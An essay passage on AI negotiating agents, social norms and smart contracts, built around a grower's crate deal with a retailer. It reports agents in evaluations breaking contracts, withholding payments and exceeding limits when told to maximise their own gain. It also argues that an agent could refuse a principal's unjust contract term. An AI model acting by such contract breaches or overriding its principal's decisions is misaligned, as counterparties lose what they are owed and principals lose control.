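The self-interested retailer always prefers to cheat, whereas the norm follower prefers to cooperate with a grower who cooperates and to cheat one who cheats. If both sides are norm followers, mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are both stable, and the result depends on what each side expects of the other.

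This means automation can weaken norms. If programs deduct the penalty after every flood, buyers will stop seeing other buyers give grace. On Bicchieri's account, even a considerate buyer may then stop giving it, though no one decided the custom was bad.

An older theory, from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, holds that people absorb their society's values in childhood and then conform because they want to, whatever others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives reasons to doubt this as a general theory. For example, new norms can arise quickly among strangers, and people's conduct often follows what they think others approve of more closely than what they approve of themselves. Under Parsons's theory, a developer might train good norms into an agent once, but if Bicchieri is right, the agent has to keep track of what the people around it currently expect.

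Observing behaviour does not always reveal a norm. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. Their norm of returning favours shaped how they behaved, but an observer would rarely have seen anyone follow it. A retailer's agent could similarly avoid the custom of grace for regular suppliers by changing growers before any of them counted as regular. Another agent that learned the trade's norms from sales records would then find no sign of the custom.

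### Norms as shared judgments

Bicchieri's theory explains why people follow a norm. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast focus on why people punish those who break one. In their model, from *What is Law?* (2011), one seller deals with two buyers who pay in advance, and there are no courts or police. The seller can save the cost of performing, c, by cheating one buyer. The buyers can punish the seller only by boycotting for one period.

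Let P be the price and δ the seller's discount factor. A boycott by the cheated buyer alone fails to deter the seller, and a boycott by both succeeds, when:

```
δP / (1 + δ)  <  c  <  2δP / (1 + 2δ)
```

Suppose the grower sells to two retailers at 10 dollars a crate and they collect the fruit, so the grower's only cost is the 6 dollars for growing and packing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 6-dollar cost falls between the limits of 4.74 and 6.43 dollars. The table shows the grower's profit over two periods for each crate sold per buyer.

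| Grower's conduct | Profit |
|---|---|
| Honest with both retailers | 15.20 |
| Cheats one, and only that retailer boycotts | 17.60 |
| Cheats one, and both retailers boycott | 14.00 |

Honesty is worthwhile only if a retailer who has lost nothing also helps punish dishonesty. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls this third-party punishment, which is distinct from retaliation by the victim and ranges from mockery to expulsion from the group.

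The retailers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Each has a private way of judging a delivery that the other can't reproduce. One may think a flood excuses a delay of six days, and the other only two. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution, such as village elders or a merchants' guild, that classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It needs no power to punish. Its judgments are useful because everybody knows that everybody else will go by them. The Knight essay adds that a classification can be entirely implicit in what people do and believe, but that larger and more varied groups tend to need somebody who can settle disagreements.

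A retailer that boycotts the grower's fruit gives up profit. In the model, it joins the boycott anyway to show that it still supports the arrangement, because everyone would lose confidence in the arrangement if it didn't. This works only if the rules are general and stable enough for each retailer to expect to benefit from them later, and if retailers with unusual needs can get those needs recognised.

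The same reasoning applies to growers who judge a retailer. One grower can't hurt a supermarket that deducted 3,000 dollars after a flood, but forty growers might if they agreed that the deduction was wrong. Agents could undermine this, because an agent instructed to find the best price would keep selling to the supermarket whatever it had done to others. A private smart contract can also hide the deduction from the other growers, whereas Hadfield and Weingast assume that everyone can see how the seller performs.

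The two theories differ on how much punishment matters. In Bicchieri's theory, some people follow a norm simply because others legitimately expect them to. Agents may not have that motive, and it almost never appeared in the models' output in *CoopEval*'s bare games. Until agents are shown to behave differently in realistic deals, the theory that relies on punishment is the safer guide to how they will act.

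### Why contracts have gaps

In 2018 Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell used the economics of contracts to explain why artificial agents may do what they are told and still do the wrong thing. Their argument starts with a theory about human agents. According to *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment*, Foresight Institute's summary of a seminar by Hadfield, economists once thought that a principal could get the desired conduct by writing a complete contract, with an instruction or reward for every relevant situation.

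Real contracts are never complete, because nobody can foresee every event, and describing even the foreseeable ones takes more effort than it is worth. Some matters, such as how hard somebody tried, are also difficult to prove afterwards. Contracts are therefore full of words like "reasonable" and "best efforts". Each gap gives one side a chance to exploit the other, which leads to distrust.

Human contracts work even though they leave much unwritten, because law and culture supply implied terms. Hadfield gives the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. If something stands in the way, the worker goes round it, although the contract doesn't mention obstacles. Hadfield explains this with Adam Smith's idea of the impartial spectator, an imagined neutral observer. The worker considers what that observer would think of somebody who knocked the obstacle over.

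A robot trained by reinforcement learning is in the same position as the worker, except that it has no spectator. Its designer specifies rewards and penalties, and this specification is incomplete for the same reasons a contract is. If the reward depends only on moving boxes quickly, the robot has no reason to avoid the obstacle. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a longer list of rewards will not solve the problem, and that researchers should work on agents that can use the surrounding norms and laws to interpret an incomplete instruction, as people do.

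The crate deal contains two incomplete contracts of this kind. The retailer's instructions to its agent don't mention floods, and neither do the terms the two agents agree on. If the retailer has told its agent only to keep costs down, the agent will refuse to return the 3,000 dollars. The retailer itself might have returned the money at once if anyone had asked.

Part of this argument is weaker for language models. Their training data includes many accounts of buyers forgiving late suppliers, so they know more about social norms than a robot that knows only its reward. However, an agent can know a norm and still not follow it. In ContractSim, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld the caterer's last payment, though it almost certainly knew that customers should pay.

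General knowledge is also not enough when norms are local. Hadfield (2025) points out in *Alignment is social* that a person in an unfamiliar community can learn what people there accept by watching and asking, but an agent given a fixed list of values by its developer may never do so. Hadfield makes the same criticism of written constitutions for AI systems. No one can apply a phrase such as "due process" without courts, rules of evidence and a way to resolve disagreements, and the same is true of "some leeway".

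In the seminar, Hadfield suggested leaving an agent unsure about what people might penalise, so that it acts cautiously, like a child guessing what would upset a parent. An agent unsure about floods would leave the 3,000 dollars in escrow and ask. But a retailer with forty growers would have little use for an agent that asked about every doubt.

### The case against rigid code

Levy objects to smart contracts because people use contracts for more than enforcement. They include terms that no court would uphold to tell each other what they expect, as some couples do when a prenuptial agreement sets a financial penalty for infidelity. They keep terms vague so that a relationship can adapt. They also choose not to enforce clear terms, while keeping the threat of enforcement as leverage. A retailer that waives a fruit supplier's 3,000-dollar penalty gains goodwill that it can draw on when fruit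 is scarce. If a smart contract collects the penalty automatically, the retailer can refund it but can no longer choose to waive it.

Levy also describes how automatic enforcement can hurt people with little money. Some lenders fitted cars with devices that disable the starter remotely as soon as a borrower falls behind. The trouble and expense of enforcing a debt used to give such borrowers a little time, and the device took that away.

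In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Jeremy Sklaroff argues that defining an agreement fully at the outset is expensive and usually impossible. A phrase such as "commercially reasonable" lets the parties wait and see what happens before they settle the details, and custom saves them from writing down what everyone in the trade already does. Code requires them to settle everything in advance. Sklaroff gives the example of a seller who makes up for poor goods by letting the customer pay sixty days late. The parties to an ordinary contract can agree to this in a conversation, but with a smart contract somebody must have provided for the change beforehand or must write a new program.

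Sklaroff also points to a dispute between the blockchain companies Ripple and R3. R3 promised to help Ripple and to negotiate in good faith over a longer partnership. In return, it received an option to buy 5 billion units of Ripple's currency at 0.85 cents each. The price then rose to about 20 cents, which made the option worth around a billion dollars. In 2017 the companies sued each other over whether the option was still valid. Neither had used a smart contract, and Sklaroff thinks "good faith" could not have been turned into code. But the example also supports his opponents, since the companies ended up in court over vague terms.

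Singh and Chopra (2018), in *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications*, propose an alternative to smart contracts called a compact. A compact sets out correct behaviour in a formal language, and the blockchain records what happened. Software reports whether the parties have satisfied or violated the terms, but it doesn't carry out the terms or move any money.

One example is a hospital that forbids nurses to share a patient's data without consent. A nurse shares a patient's records with a cardiologist during an emergency, when the patient can't consent. The software correctly reports a violation, which triggers the hospital's commitment to investigate. The hospital may then clear the nurse, or even reward him. If a smart contract had blocked the disclosure, the patient might have died.

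As a compact, the crate contract might produce this record after the flood:

```
required:   1,000 crates on Tuesday
recorded:   1,000 crates on the following Monday
            river road closed from Tuesday to Monday
status:     violated
next step:  growers' market decides what relief is due
```

The weakness is that the retailer still has the money. Singh and Chopra rely on governance and reputation to make people comply, and reputation worked poorly among the models in *CoopEval*. Without escrow, the grower also faces hold-up again.

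### The case for rigid code

Defenders of smart contracts can reply that a seller can build a known penalty into its price. If the river road has a one-in-twenty chance of closing for six days in any given week, the expected penalty is 150 dollars a week. The grower's agent can ask for 10.15 dollars a crate instead of 10 and accept the risk. A vague promise of leeway is harder to price, because it depends on the retailer's mood at the time.

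Smart contracts are also cheap to enforce. Max Raskin's *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* stresses that they can reduce transaction costs without overturning the existing social order. Levy concedes that court costs stop poorer people from claiming what they are owed, and that well-resourced parties consistently do better in court. Few growers would hire a lawyer over 1,000 dollars, so automatic payment could help a small grower more than a right to sue.

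Discretion also allows favouritism. A buyer who can waive penalties can ask for something in return, or waive them for a cousin but not for a newcomer, whereas a program applies the same rule to both.

Code does not have to be completely rigid either. According to CryptoCoinsNews, Raskin distinguishes "strong" smart contracts, which are prohibitively expensive to alter, from "weak" ones, which a court can change fairly easily. The two agents can also add exceptions before they sign, such as one that pauses the penalty while the road authority reports a closure.

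These replies are strong, but each has a limit. Charging more to cover the flood risk works only if the agent knows how often the road closes and thinks to ask. An extra 15 cents a crate would also cover the penalties only on average, over many seasons, and two floods in one season might put a small grower out of business.

A program that treats all parties equally may hide unequal terms. If a retailer's agent negotiates forty separate contracts, growers with better agents may get better flood clauses, and the programs will enforce the differences exactly. Users can also sometimes override what code has done. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund run as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about 50 million dollars. Many Ethereum users then agreed to continue from an earlier point in the record, which cancelled the theft along with legitimate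 transactions. Singh and Chopra note that a minority could not have done this. A grower who lost 3,000 dollars would have no chance of getting a similar reversal.

Exceptions written in advance help only with events somebody anticipated, and the hill road example shows that even these may need judgment. But Sklaroff's argument about cost is weaker than it was in 2018, because agents can draft and renegotiate terms for very little. A short clause could also let the program pay out the escrow however the parties direct, provided both sign. This would cover many surprises without anyone having to predict them. It fails when one side prefers the original terms, as the retailer would after a flood, because it gains 3,000 dollars by not signing.

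The default therefore matters more than the choice between code and prose. In the simple crate program, the retailer gets the penalty unless it agrees to waive it. A better program would release the undisputed 7,000 dollars as soon as the fruit arrived, and hold the other 3,000 until the parties agreed or an arbitrator they had both chosen decided. The grower would still be protected against hold-up, and neither side could gain by refusing to talk. This adds a few days' delay and the arbitrator's fee, so for a penalty of 500 dollars the automatic rule may be better. Levy accepts that smart contracts suit a stock trade better than a personal service, since a computer can verify the trade.

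### Whose norms

An arbitrator would still need to know which custom to apply. Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, so a rule may be a norm among growers in the valley and unknown to supermarket buyers in the city. The growers may sincerely believe in their rule, while the buyers may just as sincerely think that a supplier who knows the road floods should rent a warehouse across the river.

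The parties can reduce the problem by naming a custom when they sign, such as that of the valley's fruit market. If they name none, the customs of a trade they share should take priority over those of only one side, because each could expect the other to know them. The retailer shouldn't win simply because its agent was built in the city. Some customs also protect people other than the parties. The grower may give up the grace period in return for a higher price, but neither party is entitled to give up the pickers' festival.

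Communities also overlap, so a grower may belong to a village, a church, a trade association and a nation. The Knight essay describes how larger groups limit the norms of smaller ones. In the United States, for instance, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not physically abuse children. An agent needs to know these limits as well as the local custom.

Some local customs have no purpose that an outsider could guess. Hadfield calls them silly rules, and argues that they do a lot to sustain a group's system of norms even though their content is arbitrary. If growers in the valley always stack crates with the labels facing the road, an agent that reasons only about costs would ignore the custom. The growers might take this as a sign that the retailer would ignore their other customs too.

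### When the norm is unjust

Suppose buyers in the valley accept flooding as an excuse from the old farming families but not from growers who recently arrived from abroad. This may be a real norm by Bicchieri's definition, and an agent that learned the trade's customs from past deals would learn this one too. Rigid code has an advantage here, because a program that applies the same penalty to everyone would treat the newcomers better than the custom does.

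Social norms can persist even when they do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and of corruption that brings a society close to collapse. It also reports the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's view that nobody can simply amend a norm the way a legislature can amend a law.

Hadfield and Weingast's model offers no protection either, because it explains how a group can enforce its judgments, and a group can coordinate a boycott of newcomers as well as a boycott of cheats. The Knight essay adds a standard from outside the model. In a democratic order, the institution that classifies conduct should reflect the equal worth of all members and be open to their influence. The essay also explains how a group can reform a norm without disorder, by changing the official judgment through a process that people already accept,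 as legislators did when they required seat belts and required businesses to serve customers of every race. If the valley's fruit market refuses to hear newcomers, they can't change its norms this way.

Sometimes an unjust norm has less support than it seems to. Bicchieri cites a survey in Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If the valley's buyers are in the same position, each denies grace to newcomers because he thinks the others expect it. Agents could ask their principals in confidence whether they like the custom and publish the totals. Once the buyers knew that most of them disliked it, they would have much less reason to keep it.

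If most buyers do support the custom, publishing their views would only confirm it. The agent must then follow the custom, refuse, or leave the decision to its principal. If it follows the custom, it takes part in the discrimination. But an agent that overrides any norm it judges to be wrong is also dangerous, particularly if a large retailer uses it to negotiate with thousands of growers. According to Bicchieri, norms rest on what people expect of one another, so an agent making that many deals could change a custom across a whole region without anyone voting for the change.

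The two risks are not equally serious in this case. If the retailer's agent gives every grower the same grace, the newcomers gain a protection that the trade already considers fair for others, and the old families lose nothing. The agent should tell the retailer its proposal before signing anything, because the money belongs to the retailer and other buyers may object. If the retailer insists on the unequal custom, the agent should openly refuse to write it into the contract.

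## Building norms into the bargaining

An agent will refuse an unjust term only if something besides its principal's profit affects which deals it accepts. A designer can build in a norm as a limit, which rules out deals that violate it, or as a weight, which makes the agent less likely to accept them.

### Limits and weights

Suppose the grower's pickers work for a subcontractor, and the agents are considering two versions of the crate contract. Deal A gives the retailer and the grower a combined gain of 4,000 dollars a week, but the pickers have to work at night, and the accidents and lost sleep do them 3,000 dollars' worth of harm. Deal B allows picking only by day, which reduces the combined gain to 3,000 dollars but harms nobody.

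An agent with a strict limit on harm to third parties chooses B, however profitable A is. An agent that puts a weight w on harm compares two scores:

```
score of A = 4,000 - 3,000w
score of B = 3,000

B wins when w > 1/3
```

If w is a quarter, A scores 3,250 and the pickers work nights. If the agent counts harm in full, A scores only 1,000 and loses, but a version of A that earned the two sides more than 6,000 dollars would still win. In effect, a weight lets the two sides harm outsiders whenever they earn enough from the deal, without compensating them.

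A limit can be too strict. Suppose the alternative to B is a deal worth 3,900 dollars in which an early lorry wakes the neighbours, causing 10 dollars' worth of harm. Under a ban on all harm, the agents would still choose B, giving up 900 dollars to prevent 10 dollars' worth of harm. It seems sensible to use limits for injuries and weights for nuisances.

Weights also depend on someone's estimate of the harm, and the subcontractor has an incentive to understate it. If it reports 800 dollars of harm instead of 3,000, an agent that counts harm in full scores A at 3,200 and accepts it. A ban on night picking is harder to evade because the agent only needs to know the hours. But the designer has to think of night picking in advance, and the subcontractor can obey the ban while making the pickers work dangerously fast by day.

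### Negotiating over norms

Two principals' limits may conflict. The grower's agent might refuse to have anyone pick fruit on the day of the harvest festival, while the retailer's agent refuses to go a week without a delivery. The agents can still reach a deal if they can revise the norms.

In *Nova* (2021), Reyhan Aydoğan, Munindar Singh and colleagues built an agent that negotiates over a set of norms instead of a price. Its designers give it values to promote, such as patient safety or privacy, and rules for revising norms to promote them. In the crate deal, the norm might be that the grower delivers every Tuesday. The grower's agent, promoting tradition, adds an exception for the festival. The retailer's agent, promoting fresh stock, accepts the exception if that week's fruit comes on the Monday.

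Human participants negotiated against the Nova agent and against an agent with a simpler strategy. The Nova agent reached better agreements faster, and in some settings participants found it more collaborative and transparent. These results are encouraging, but the agent can only work with the values people state, and the pickers, who care most about the festival, have no agent in the negotiation. Also, if the retailer's agent gives way whenever the other side mentions a tradition, growers will profit from inventing traditions.

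A norm that suits everyone today may not suit them in five years. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring how well a community's norms fit its members' values. They treat each principal and agent as a pair, and hold the principal more accountable the more autonomous the agent is. A community is in equilibrium when its members can follow its norms while acting on their own values. When they can't, the community can revise the norm, or the members can reconsider their values.

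It is hard to detect when a norm no longer suits people. One violation may mean nothing, but repeated violations, open disputes and falling trust are signs of a poor fit. Compliance alone is a poor guide, because people may comply out of fear. In the valley where buyers deny newcomers a grace period after floods, every buyer might comply even if most dislike the custom. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that members test such norms by breaking them in small, low-risk ways and explaining why. For example, a buyer could give one newcomer two days' grace and tell the other buyers the reason.

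They also warn that norms can change too quickly for people to coordinate. Agents make this more likely. If a retailer's agent renegotiated its flood terms with forty growers every week, there would be no settled custom for anyone to learn. The proposal is a research agenda with no working system. It leaves problems open, including how to combine many people's values in one measure without overlooking a minority, such as the newcomers.

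### Prosocial agents

No negotiation can produce a norm for every situation. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that agents must therefore be prosocial, giving weight to other parties' gains as well as their own. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good joint result.

Their argument starts from incomplete contracts. A contract's terms can depend only on the data it receives, so one rule has to cover every situation that produces the same data. Suppose the oracle reports that the river road has closed, but not whether the detour over the hill would cost the grower 1,000 dollars or 4,000. The detour would save the retailer 2,000 dollars, so the grower should take it if it costs 1,000 dollars and wait if it costs 4,000. Huang and colleagues call such a group of situations incontractible,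 because no single course of action is best in all of them.

They measure how prosocial an agent is by a number λ:

```
agent's score = own gain + λ × total gain of all the agents
```

A selfish agent has a λ of 0. As λ grows, the agent's own gain matters less and less in comparison with the total.

Huang and colleagues define the cooperation gap as the difference between the highest possible total gain and the best total that selfish agents can reach in a Nash equilibrium, averaged over all situations. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its choice alone. The main theorem applies when, under every available contract, there is a nonzero chance of a situation in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium. It states that the gap is then greater than zero whichever contract the agents use. If λ is high enough, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium in those situations, and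 the gap can close.

The conclusion nearly restates the assumption, since selfish agents who cannot reach the best outcome in some situations will fall short of it on average. It is unclear how often real contracts create such situations. The contract in the flood example does not, because the daily penalty already makes the detour worthwhile for the grower only when it costs less than 2,000 dollars, and the program doesn't need data on that cost.

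Hidden effort is a better case for the theorem. Suppose careful packing costs the grower 1 dollar a crate and saves the retailer 2 dollars in spoiled fruit, but the scanner only counts crates. A selfish grower packs carelessly, although careful packing would raise the total gain by 1,000 dollars a week. A prosocial agent packs carefully when λ is above 1, meaning it counts the retailer's gain at least half as much as the grower's. The grower is then a dollar a crate worse off unless the price rises. Both sides would gain if the price rose by 1.50 dollars a crate, but the retailer would agree only if it could tell that the grower's agent was prosocial.

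### Testing prosocial agents

Huang and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, each player chose whether to cooperate and whether to make a high or low effort, which was hidden from any contract. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's total, and some were given neither instruction. They played without a contract, with a prose contract that nobody enforced, or with a contract that a separate coding agent turned into a program. The table shows how often the players reached the best joint outcome, averaged over the five models.

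| Contract | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prose, not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Code, enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents with an enforced contract cooperated about 82 per cent of the time, but they often put in little effort. In a simpler version without the choice of effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank to 16 percentage points, a gap that could be due to chance. This supports the claim that contracts fail when the behaviour that matters cannot be observed.

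In a longer game, agents fished from a shared pond whose stock regrew each month. Prosocial instructions raised the group's total gain by about 120 points and made the pond last about four months longer. Prose contracts raised the total by about 30 points. Enforced contracts lowered it by about 28 points when the regrowth was predictable, because the agents set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of the rounds in which the contract was provably inefficient. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28.2 per cent of rounds, though the program stopped them.

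Prosocial agents did so well partly because the games were easy for them. The outcome with the highest total payoff was also the fair one and the best for each player, so an agent told to maximise the total never had to sacrifice anyone. Near-perfect scores in these games show mainly that the models follow instructions. A harder test would use games in which the highest total requires one player to lose.

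The results for agents given no instruction also complicate the conclusion that contracts are not enough. Huang and colleagues estimate, from how these agents played the simpler games without a contract, that four of the five models have a λ of about zero. But once the agents had agreed on a prose contract, they reached the best outcome in almost nine games out of ten, even though nobody enforced it or could check their effort. Enforcing the contract did not improve the results. Perhaps agents don't need to be as prosocial as the theorem suggests, provided that no one tells them to be selfish. In ContractSim, agents were instructed to maximise their own gain, and they broke many contracts until they were told in one sentence not to.

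A contract that got selfish agents to put in high effort would be stronger evidence against the argument. Spot checks backed by fines might achieve this. If an inspector opens one delivery in ten, a fine of more than 10 dollars a crate makes careless packing unprofitable. But that fine is more than the price of the fruit, and a small grower might not be able to pay it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply if penalties can be as large as necessary, but they regard such settings as unrealistic.

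The greatest practical weakness is that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones. A single selfish agent can cause the pond to collapse, and does better than the others until then. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect each other's code for a prosocial setting before they deal. This has the same problem as Tennenholtz's programs that read each other, since nobody can reliably predict a language model's conduct by inspecting it. Without such a check, users would probably abandon prosocial agents for those that earned more, as they did with weaker models in *CoopEval*'s simulation. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2010 result that altruism worsens outcomes in some routing games, although those games aren't social dilemmas.

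Prosociality in this sense would also do little to make the crate contract fair. The total gain is 4 dollars a crate at any price between 8 and 12, so λ has no effect on how hard an agent haggles over the split. The total also covers only the agents in the game. Two highly prosocial agents would choose deal A, with a total of 4,000, over deal B, with a total of 3,000, unless their designers had included the pickers. With the pickers included, A is worth 1,000 and B is worth 3,000.

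### What everyone affected could accept

Even a total that includes the pickers doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The test in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is whether any affected person, considered separately, could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the objections must be personal, individual and generic. A personal objection concerns what the principle would do to the person who makes it. An individual objection is weighed on its own, so a thousand people cannot add their small complaints together. A generic objection would apply to anyone in the same position, and doesn't rest on one person's unusual tastes.

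Suppose the retailer and the grower split their gains evenly, so that choosing B over A costs each of them 500 dollars a week. The table shows how the approaches differ when the 3,000 dollars of harm falls on different people.

| Harm from deal A | Limit on all harm | Full weight on harm | Contractualist test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picker loses 3,000 dollars | B | B | B |
| 3,000 neighbours lose 1 dollar each | B | B | Probably A |

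In the second case, no neighbour's objection to A is as strong as the retailer's objection to B. However, the test compares more than sums of money. If ten pickers lose 300 dollars each, each loses less than the retailer would, but they can still reasonably reject A because 300 dollars may be half a picker's weekly wage.

An agent can't consult everyone affected before each decision. The psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues argued in *When rules are over-ruled* (2024) that people sometimes judge whether they may break a rule through virtual bargaining, which means imagining what the parties would agree to if they could bargain. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* treats virtual bargaining as a practical version of Scanlon's test and proposes to model the imagined bargain as an exchange of arguments that a computer can evaluate.

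After the flood, the retailer's agent could work out what the two sides would have agreed if they had discussed the road before signing. They would probably have chosen the hill road and shared the extra haulage cost, so the agent could propose those terms without waiting for a dispute.

However, people may agree to terms they could reasonably reject. Pickers with no other work might accept night shifts for an extra 5 dollars a week. Deal A would pass a virtual bargain that copies their weak position, but it might fail Scanlon's test, because having no alternative does not reduce the harm. An agent whose principal profits from deal A may also overestimate how readily the pickers would agree when it imagines the bargain, so it should ask them if it can.

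*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) describes another method based on agreement, universalization, which means asking "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" This helps explain why traders tolerate some bluffs and condemn others. If every agent pretended to be patient and conceded late, the crates would still sell for about 10 dollars, but the negotiation would take longer. But if every grower's agent invented rival buyers, retailers would stop believing such claims, and a grower with a real offer from another buyer could not use it. An agent could run this check without a list of forbidden tactics.

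Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that agents can't reason well about values because of the form designers supply them in. A preference records only that someone chose one thing over another, so a picker who takes night shifts for the extra pay leaves the same record as one who takes them for fear of being fired. When values are written as plain text, as in many instructions to language models, the model has to guess what the words mean, and slogans can easily take the place of values. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which would separate values from passing tastes and pressures, and record why people hold those values and how the values relate to one another.

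They include win-win negotiation among the uses of such models. In the crate deal, the agents could commit themselves to a value and its reason as well as to an action:

```
action:  no picking between 8 in the evening and 5 in the morning
value:   pickers get enough rest and light to work safely
reason:  tired people in the dark have accidents
```

In a heatwave, the safest time to pick may be from half past four until the sun gets hot. On its own, the first line forbids this, but with the other two the agents could allow an earlier start in exchange for lamps and an earlier finish. A retailer could also cite "safety" to get fruit at whatever hour suited it, so the parties would still need someone to judge the claim. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

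### Loyalty and fairness

All these methods can cost the principal money. A grower would probably look for another agent after learning that its current one had accepted 94 cents a crate less than it could have got, out of consideration for a supermarket. *Loyal Agent Evals*, a legal test suite, accordingly takes as its baseline fiduciary duty, the duty of someone such as a trustee to put another person's interests first. Its April 2026 run used 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. A test of loyalty is useful to a principal, but a perfectly loyal agent could still treat the counterparty badly.

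In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this conflict. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays the report, in which two people with knowledge of the matter said the company wanted to know how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. The examples ranged from haggling over goods to negotiating a salary. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment, and the report doesn't describe any advice the company received.

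Lawyers mostly resolve the conflict with limits on how they may bargain. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but a statement about the price a client would accept ordinarily doesn't count as a statement of material fact. By this standard, the grower's agent may say that it won't go below 10 dollars when its limit is 8, but may not invent a rival buyer. Lawyers aren't expected to give the other side's gain half the weight of their client's. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a lawyer, a language model has no licence that it could lose for lying.

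One idea that Anthropic explored was for the user to sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. For the retailer it might look like this:

```
aim:        lowest price, at most 12 dollars a crate
never:      make false claims, agree to night picking,
            or accept an obvious typing error
ask first:  before keeping a penalty of more than 1,000 dollars
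may spend:  up to 200 dollars a week to keep a good supplier
```

The rule about typing errors would apply if the grower's agent offered a price of 1 dollar when it meant 10. An agent told only to get the lowest price would accept, and the grower would lose 7 dollars on every crate. The last line lets the agent be generous, but only with money the retailer has agreed to spend. A document like this makes it clear who chose each concession, so the agent can treat the grower decently without being disloyal to the retailer.

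Principals may also lose less by being fair than they fear. In Project Swap, the book-trading experiment, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sixth of the gain from a stronger model. But people like different books, so a good swap can please both sides. When the retailer and the grower bargain over price, every dollar that one gains comes from the other, so a ruthless agent could have a much larger advantage.

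Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client and pass a licensing exam. They suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

Unequal skill is harder to deal with. Suppose the grower's weak agent accepts 8.10 dollars a crate. The retailer's agent has not lied, exploited a typing error or harmed a third party, yet the retailer gets 46,800 of the 48,000 dollars at stake. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the negotiation competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative. She added that the gap could widen instead if the strongest agents went mainly to those with the most resources.

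The retailer could tell its agent to aim for an even split, which would cost it 22,800 dollars over the season. A competitor that did not do the same could then undercut its retail prices. Few retailers are likely to do this alone, so a norm of fair prices for weaker suppliers would probably need outside guidance that applies to every buyer's agent.

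## Institutions that tell agents what is acceptable

A developer could try to train a norm of fair prices for weak suppliers into every buyer's agent, but norms keep changing after training ends. Suppose that in week five of the crate contract, the valley's growers and buyers agree to extend the customary grace period after a flood from two days to four. An agent that learned the old custom would still deduct 500 dollars on the third day, offending people who would have accepted the same deduction a month earlier.

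Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that agents must find out what a community accepts when they act. They use the term "democratic matrix" for the everyday dealings, such as buying fruit, in which people uphold and revise shared rules. If firms refuse to trade with partners that ignore court orders, they give everyone a reason to obey the courts. Once agents choose most trading partners, that reason will depend on whether agents also refuse such partners.

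Even an up-to-date rulebook has gaps, as contracts do. "Four days' grace after a flood" does not settle what happens if mud closes the road a week after the water has gone. People take these questions to a classification institution, such as the elders or the guild in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Hadfield and her co-authors want similar bodies that software can consult as fast as agents trade.

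### Competence and compliance

The Knight essay puts these ideas into mathematical form. It describes a community's norms with two functions, for any situation s and action a:

```
C(s, a)   1 if the action is punishable in that situation, 0 if not
σ(s, a)   how likely each possible response is when others see it
```

In the valley, C might be 1 for keeping a penalty after a flood, and σ might give each grower a 30 per cent chance of refusing the retailer's next order. The community is stable when its members follow a pattern of conduct, π*, and none of them could gain by being the only one to abandon it. C, σ and π* make up the normative environment, θ. A newly arrived agent does not know θ, so it starts with beliefs about θ and revises them as people react.

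Normative competence measures how much worse an agent does because of this ignorance. An agent is competent to within ε if, averaged over the environments it might enter, it scores at most ε lower than an agent that knows θ from the start. The score includes losses from any punishment.

Suppose a retailer's agent buys from growers in many valleys. In half of the valleys, growers respond to a 3,000-dollar flood penalty with a boycott that costs the retailer 8,000 dollars. In the other half, growers don't object to the penalty. A reliable answer about a valley's custom costs 100 dollars.

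| Agent | Where growers object | Where nobody minds | Average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every custom | 0 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Asks first | −100 | 2,900 | 1,400 | 100 |
| Always refunds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Always keeps the money | −5,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 | 2,500 |

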